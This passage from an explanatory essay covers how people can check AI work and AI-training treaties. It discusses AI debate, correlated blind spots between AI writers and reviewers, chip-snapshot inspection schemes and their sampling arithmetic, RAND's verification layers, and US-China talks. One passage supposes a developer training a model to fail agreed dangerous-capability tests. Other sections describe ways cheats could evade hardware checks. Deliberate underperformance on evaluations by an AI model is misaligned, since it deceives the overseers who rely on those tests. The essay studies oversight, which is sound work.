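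In their model, qualified checkers also become scarcer. People learn to judge work by first doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. Experienced staff also turn their knowledge into training data for their own replacements. Sumner's case fits the first part of this argument. He could tell whether the agents' code matched the original partly because he had written so much of the original by hand. An engineer who had only supervised agents might have struggled.

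### AI that helps people judge

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. Many expect AI to extend what people can judge, since judging work is usually easier than doing it. In the simplest case, a model can point out suspected faults for a person to confirm, as Leike suggests for code.

AI criticism saves people time when it leads them to a particular place they can inspect. In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which step worried them and asked it to compare the paper with the Lean code. In under four minutes, it identified the lines that required five derivatives instead of four, which an expert can confirm by reading two short passages. Lee got a less useful answer when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results. The output described the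 result as "a serious hallucination" and recommended a complete expert audit, the expensive job that an AI critic should make unnecessary.

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. For example, system A might say that 1,024 invoices add up to $50,000 and system B might say this is wrong, while the judge has no time to add them all.

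1. A states a separate total for each half of the invoices. The judge confirms that the two totals add up to $50,000.
2. If $50,000 is wrong, at least one of the two totals must be wrong too, and B picks it.
3. A splits that half in the same way, and B picks again.
4. After ten rounds, one invoice is left. The judge looks at it and sees who was right.

The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice instead of 1,024. If A's figures were all correct, B ends up disputing an invoice that A reported correctly, and loses. In training, developers would reward the winner, so that each system learns that a false claim is likely to fail.

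Few real disputes can be divided this neatly. For example, whether a change to Bun is safe depends on how distant parts of the program interact. A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, and the judge may side with the more persuasive debater. A debate also settles only one question at a time so, like any check of a single answer, it is limited as a way to certify everything a system might do.

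Ma doubts that better AI checkers will be enough for science. Existing tools find too few of the significant errors in papers to serve as a filter. Better tools would not stop people who profit from unreliable papers, because they can keep using cheap, error-prone models. Ma also points out that one improvement in writing lets one person produce many more papers, while each paper still needs its own check. This objection is weaker when computers can check the work cheaply, as with formal proofs, than when checking requires understanding the whole argument.

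### Errors that the writer and the checker share

An AI reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the work. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If two reviewers miss them independently, only 1% get past both. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the faults each misses are of a kind that no copy recognises, at least 5% of all faults will get past them, however many reviewers there are. The students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together for a similar reason. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because of such shared blind spots.

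In the Bun port, the writers and reviewers were all copies of Claude. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers could keep them from being persuaded by it to accept bad code, but could not give them knowledge that Claude lacks. The reviewers did catch real bugs, including one where the new code released memory that another part of the program was still using, and would then have released it again. Sumner does not report what share of the bugs they caught. He says most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. An agent that missed the difference when translating such a line might well miss it when reviewing. This evidence is only suggestive, since human reviewers could have missed the same lines.

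A checker that works differently from the model is less likely to share its mistakes. The compiler, the tests and Lean all apply fixed rules, however convincing the code looks. Since the port, Bun's developers have also run a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs, on the parts of Bun that read files and code. The fuzzer has run these parts 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude writes and people review.

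## Checking an international agreement on AI training

If states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the others were complying, but a government can't test a model that a rival country is training in secret. The main proposals for checking compliance have inspectors examine computing hardware and mostly don't cover the safety of the models.

### Counting computation

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make chips advanced enough. The chips are expensive and need a great deal of power and cooling, so most of them go to companies that run data centres. A state would find a building full of these chips much harder to hide than a file.

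Finding the building is not enough to know what it is used for. Shavit points out that a developer can use the same hardware to train a model for medical research or for crime, and that at most the code and data differ. He compares this to uranium centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer and in a different arrangement, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore checks where states have nuclear plants and how they use them.

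Whether anyone has carried out a training run above a given size is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe. A run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips performed, which does not depend on what users later ask the model to do or on whether the model recognises a test. One trace of an illegal run proves a violation, and states can look for one without first agreeing on what "safe" means. A large run also occupies its chips for months and can leave traces on them, whereas soldiers can load a permitted program onto a drone in the hours before an inspection.

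### Snapshots, records and re-runs

Shavit's scheme creates those traces deliberately:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised chip, starting at the factory and updating it after every sale.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory. (Weights are a model's parameters, and a large model has so many that each chip holds only a portion.) The developer keeps this snapshot, and the chip stores a hash of it, the same kind of short code that Gubrud and Altmann would use to seal records of drone attacks.
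3. For every run, the developer keeps a record of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of this record.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory and either visits them or has them sent to a neutral site. There the inspector confirms each serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
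5. The developer must say which run produced each hash. On a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, the two sides re-run a few stretches of the training and see whether each one leads from its starting checkpoint to the next.
6. Programs on the same computers check whether the run obeyed the treaty, for example by adding up its operations or searching its data for banned material.

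Suppose a developer trains a banned model and claims that the chips were training a small translation program. An inspector picks one of the chips and finds the hash of a snapshot of the model's weights. Only the original snapshot matches that hash, so the developer has to hand over the banned model's weights and explain how training a translation program produced them. The data and settings of a training run almost completely determine the millions or billions of values in a snapshot, so inventing an innocent history that ends in the same values would probably be very hard.

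Re-running only a sample of the training reduces the cost of checking it. If a record has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original computing. Ten stretches chosen at random have a 97% chance of including a false one if 30% of the record is false, but only a 10% chance if 1% is.

This is the least finished part of the scheme. Small random differences in the hardware mean that a repeated stretch of training never exactly matches the original, so inspectors must accept close matches. Researchers have already found ways to fool the technique Shavit builds on, which was designed to prove who trained a model. A state hiding an illegal run would be a stronger opponent than the thieves that technique was meant to guard against, because it knows the true record and might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. The inspectors' main advantage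 is that the developer must commit to a record before learning how they will test it. They could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a country owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 314 Nvidia H100 chips, the type Shavit uses in his estimates. If each chip logs a snapshot once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in any 30-day period. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot from it is therefore 314/100,000 × 0.95, or about 0.003.

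The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of catching the run, this must fall to 0.1:

*n* = ln(0.1)/ln(1 − *q*), which is close to 2.3/*q*.

The answer is 771 inspections a year, or about 64 every 30 days. It comes from the same formula as for failure-free testing, with 2.3 in place of 3 because the required confidence is 90% instead of 95%. Raising the confidence to 95% would take about 1,000 inspections a year.

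A cheat gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer. With half as many chips, a one-year training run would take two years, so each inspection would be half as likely to find one of the chips, but there would be twice as many inspections.

| Size of the hidden run, in operations | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million |
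|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Not possible in a year | 58 |

Bigger training runs are easier to catch because they use a larger share of a country's chips. Catching a run that used 1% of the chips for a year would take about 240 inspections, however many chips the country had.

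Snapshots from before a training run reaches the legal limit do not prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The figures in the table therefore count only computing beyond the limit, and the scheme reliably catches only runs at least twice the legal size. Inspectors could compensate by searching for runs half as large, which would double the number of inspections.

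Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ operations, if each inspected 1,000 chips a year. He assumes chips three times as fast as the H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, the 232 inspectors would cost about $70 million a year, less than the lowest estimate of what the START missile treaty would cost the United States alone.

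Besides inspectors' pay, the costs would include the computing time developers lose whenever chips pause for a snapshot, their storage for checkpoints that can each fill terabytes, and the re-runs. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to the amount of computing checked, and says developers would accept an extra 1% much more readily than 20%. On a $1 billion training run, an extra 1% would be $10 million and an extra 20% would be $200 million. Even 20%, a ratio of 0.2, is far below the ratio of 9 for the first seL4 proof, but that proof was meant to show that a program behaves correctly, while treaty inspectors would learn only which runs took place.

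### Six layers of evidence

The sampling works only if the directory is complete and the chips log honestly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, list four things that a verifier has to establish:

- The training runs that a state declares really produced the models and outputs it says they did.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
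- Known data centres did no large-scale work besides what the state declared.
- The state has no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips big enough to break the rules.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build one, and the overall chance of detecting cheating will be 30%.

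Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each with its own way of establishing all four points:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips securely log what they do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
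| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked | The analysis has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another's AI projects | Other states cannot easily check what an agency claims to have found |

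Inspectors can use the sensors to audit what a data centre declares. If the declared training should have used 60 megawatt-hours of electricity and the meter shows 100, the owner has to explain the other 40. Inspectors could fit sensors and some taps to existing chips, but built-in features help only with chips that have them.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, so states could start using them sooner. An agreement signed in the near future would therefore depend heavily on employees, some of them in countries that punish people for revealing state secrets. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

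Several mediocre layers could add up to good evidence. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, a cheat would have a 1.6% chance of escaping them all. But the layers are only "largely" independent. A government that keeps its secret project to a few loyal people makes whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying all less likely to expose it, much as one difficult input made several of the students' programs fail in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, at least one of the six would do so in about a quarter of reviews.

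Some hardware could block forbidden work as well as detect it. This would enforce the agreement in advance, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could use it to switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

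### Ways around the chips

Hardware checks become less useful if dangerous models need less hardware. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so the number of operations needed for a given ability falls. If it halves every year, then after five years a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about as many as GPT-3 did. According to the table, catching that run among 100,000 chips would require 24,300 inspections a year instead of 771, and faster chips would raise the number further. Shavit replies that the runs of most concern may be those near the frontier, which give society the least time to adapt and will probably remain large. On this view, the scheme delays the spread of a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it permanently.

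A cheat could also split a run between several places. Shavit's scheme still works if all of them use specialised chips, because inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. If several companies each contribute a small share, inspectors have to treat the world's chips as one stock, and can then catch only the largest runs at reasonable cost. The scheme does not cover ordinary gaming chips, which exchange data far more slowly (64 gigabytes per second for one popular model, against 900 for the H100). This makes large runs on them slow and expensive, but perhaps not impossible. Shavit suggests regulating the high-capacity switches that connect gaming chips if such runs become practical.

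Hidden stocks of chips are harder to deal with. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places unknown to any government. Any training run small enough to fit on the missing chips would go undetected. These chips matter less as they age, so the earlier governments started a directory, the more useful it would become. Some known chips would also be hard to monitor, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling. Until inspectors can reliably distinguish this work from AI training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging.

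After the main training run, developers can adapt a model for a harmful purpose with comparatively little computing, and Shavit also does not claim to detect this. Reinforcement learning complicates one of his defences against forged records, which is to make developers commit to their training data before a run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts may generate the data as the run proceeds. This is a serious limitation now that OpenAI's safety rules concentrate on this stage of training.

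Inspectors may detect a training run too late. By the arithmetic above, they have a good chance of catching a run within a month of its end, but its owner could have copied the model by then. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle an illegal missile silo, but nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. To stop a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to look for much smaller runs and sample continuously.

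Developers also have secrets to protect, chiefly their models, data and training methods. Hashes and trusted computers let an inspector learn whether a training run obeyed the rules without seeing the model, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security that makes armed drones so hard to inspect. But both sides must then trust the hardware. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors look for physical damage. They might miss a weakness that a chipmaker had built in for its own government. Shavit recommends publishing the designs of the security components so that rivals can examine them, though someone would still have to confirm that each factory followed the published design.

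### Rules that bring the safety question back

A limit on the size of training runs is only a stand-in for what states care about. Shavit notes that researchers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do from its size. A strict limit would therefore stop some harmless models, and a loose one would permit some dangerous ones.

States could write rules that address their real concern more directly. Baker and colleagues give examples such as requiring regular tests for risks to international security and banning wide deployment while those risks remain unmanageable. Their methods could show that a state tested the same model it trained and deployed, that it ran the agreed tests, and that the model scored below the agreed threshold. They would not show that the tests measure danger well, a problem Baker and colleagues leave to others while noting that existing evaluations are limited.

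If a treaty banned models that can shut down a hospital's computers, inspectors could confirm that a model had failed 50 agreed tasks, but they could not easily tell whether its developer had trained it to fail. The developer would have a motive to do so if a high score blocked a release worth billions of dollars. Inspectors would face all the difficulties that METR and Apollo face inside American companies, but they would be dealing with a foreign government instead of a company.

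Rules about deployment would also extend inspections to every large data centre that runs a finished model. Small deployments would mostly escape inspection, since a few people can run one copy of a model on a few chips. Baker and colleagues see this as an advantage, because inspecting small-scale computing would intrude on ordinary people's machines. They accept that a dangerous model may do harm even in a small deployment.

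### Employees ask for brakes

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on these problems. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It asks the government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

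The statement does not ask for a pause or name a verification method. Its signatories disagree about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in comments to CNN. Inspections would be one way to turn this support into an agreement that companies could trust their competitors to keep.

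### The United States and China

Governments have so far agreed to hold talks on AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange for November.

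Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the incident channel. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

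Neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. In public, Xi called more generally for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which takes his remarks from the state news agency.

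The incident channel is more practical, and it requires no inspectors because each country chooses what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A treaty on training would need similar domestic reporting, since inspectors can only compare what they find with what a state has declared. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

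Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an international inspectorate for now. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept a limit on training, and countries that are behind may suspect that the limit is meant to keep them there.

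Chip policy is also dividing the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, while China builds its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Export controls give American officials a reason to track chips, as Shavit's directory would require. But the more chips China makes, the more the directory would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories. Shavit hoped that verified rules on training would let governments relax export controls, because a seller could then check what a buyer did with the chips.
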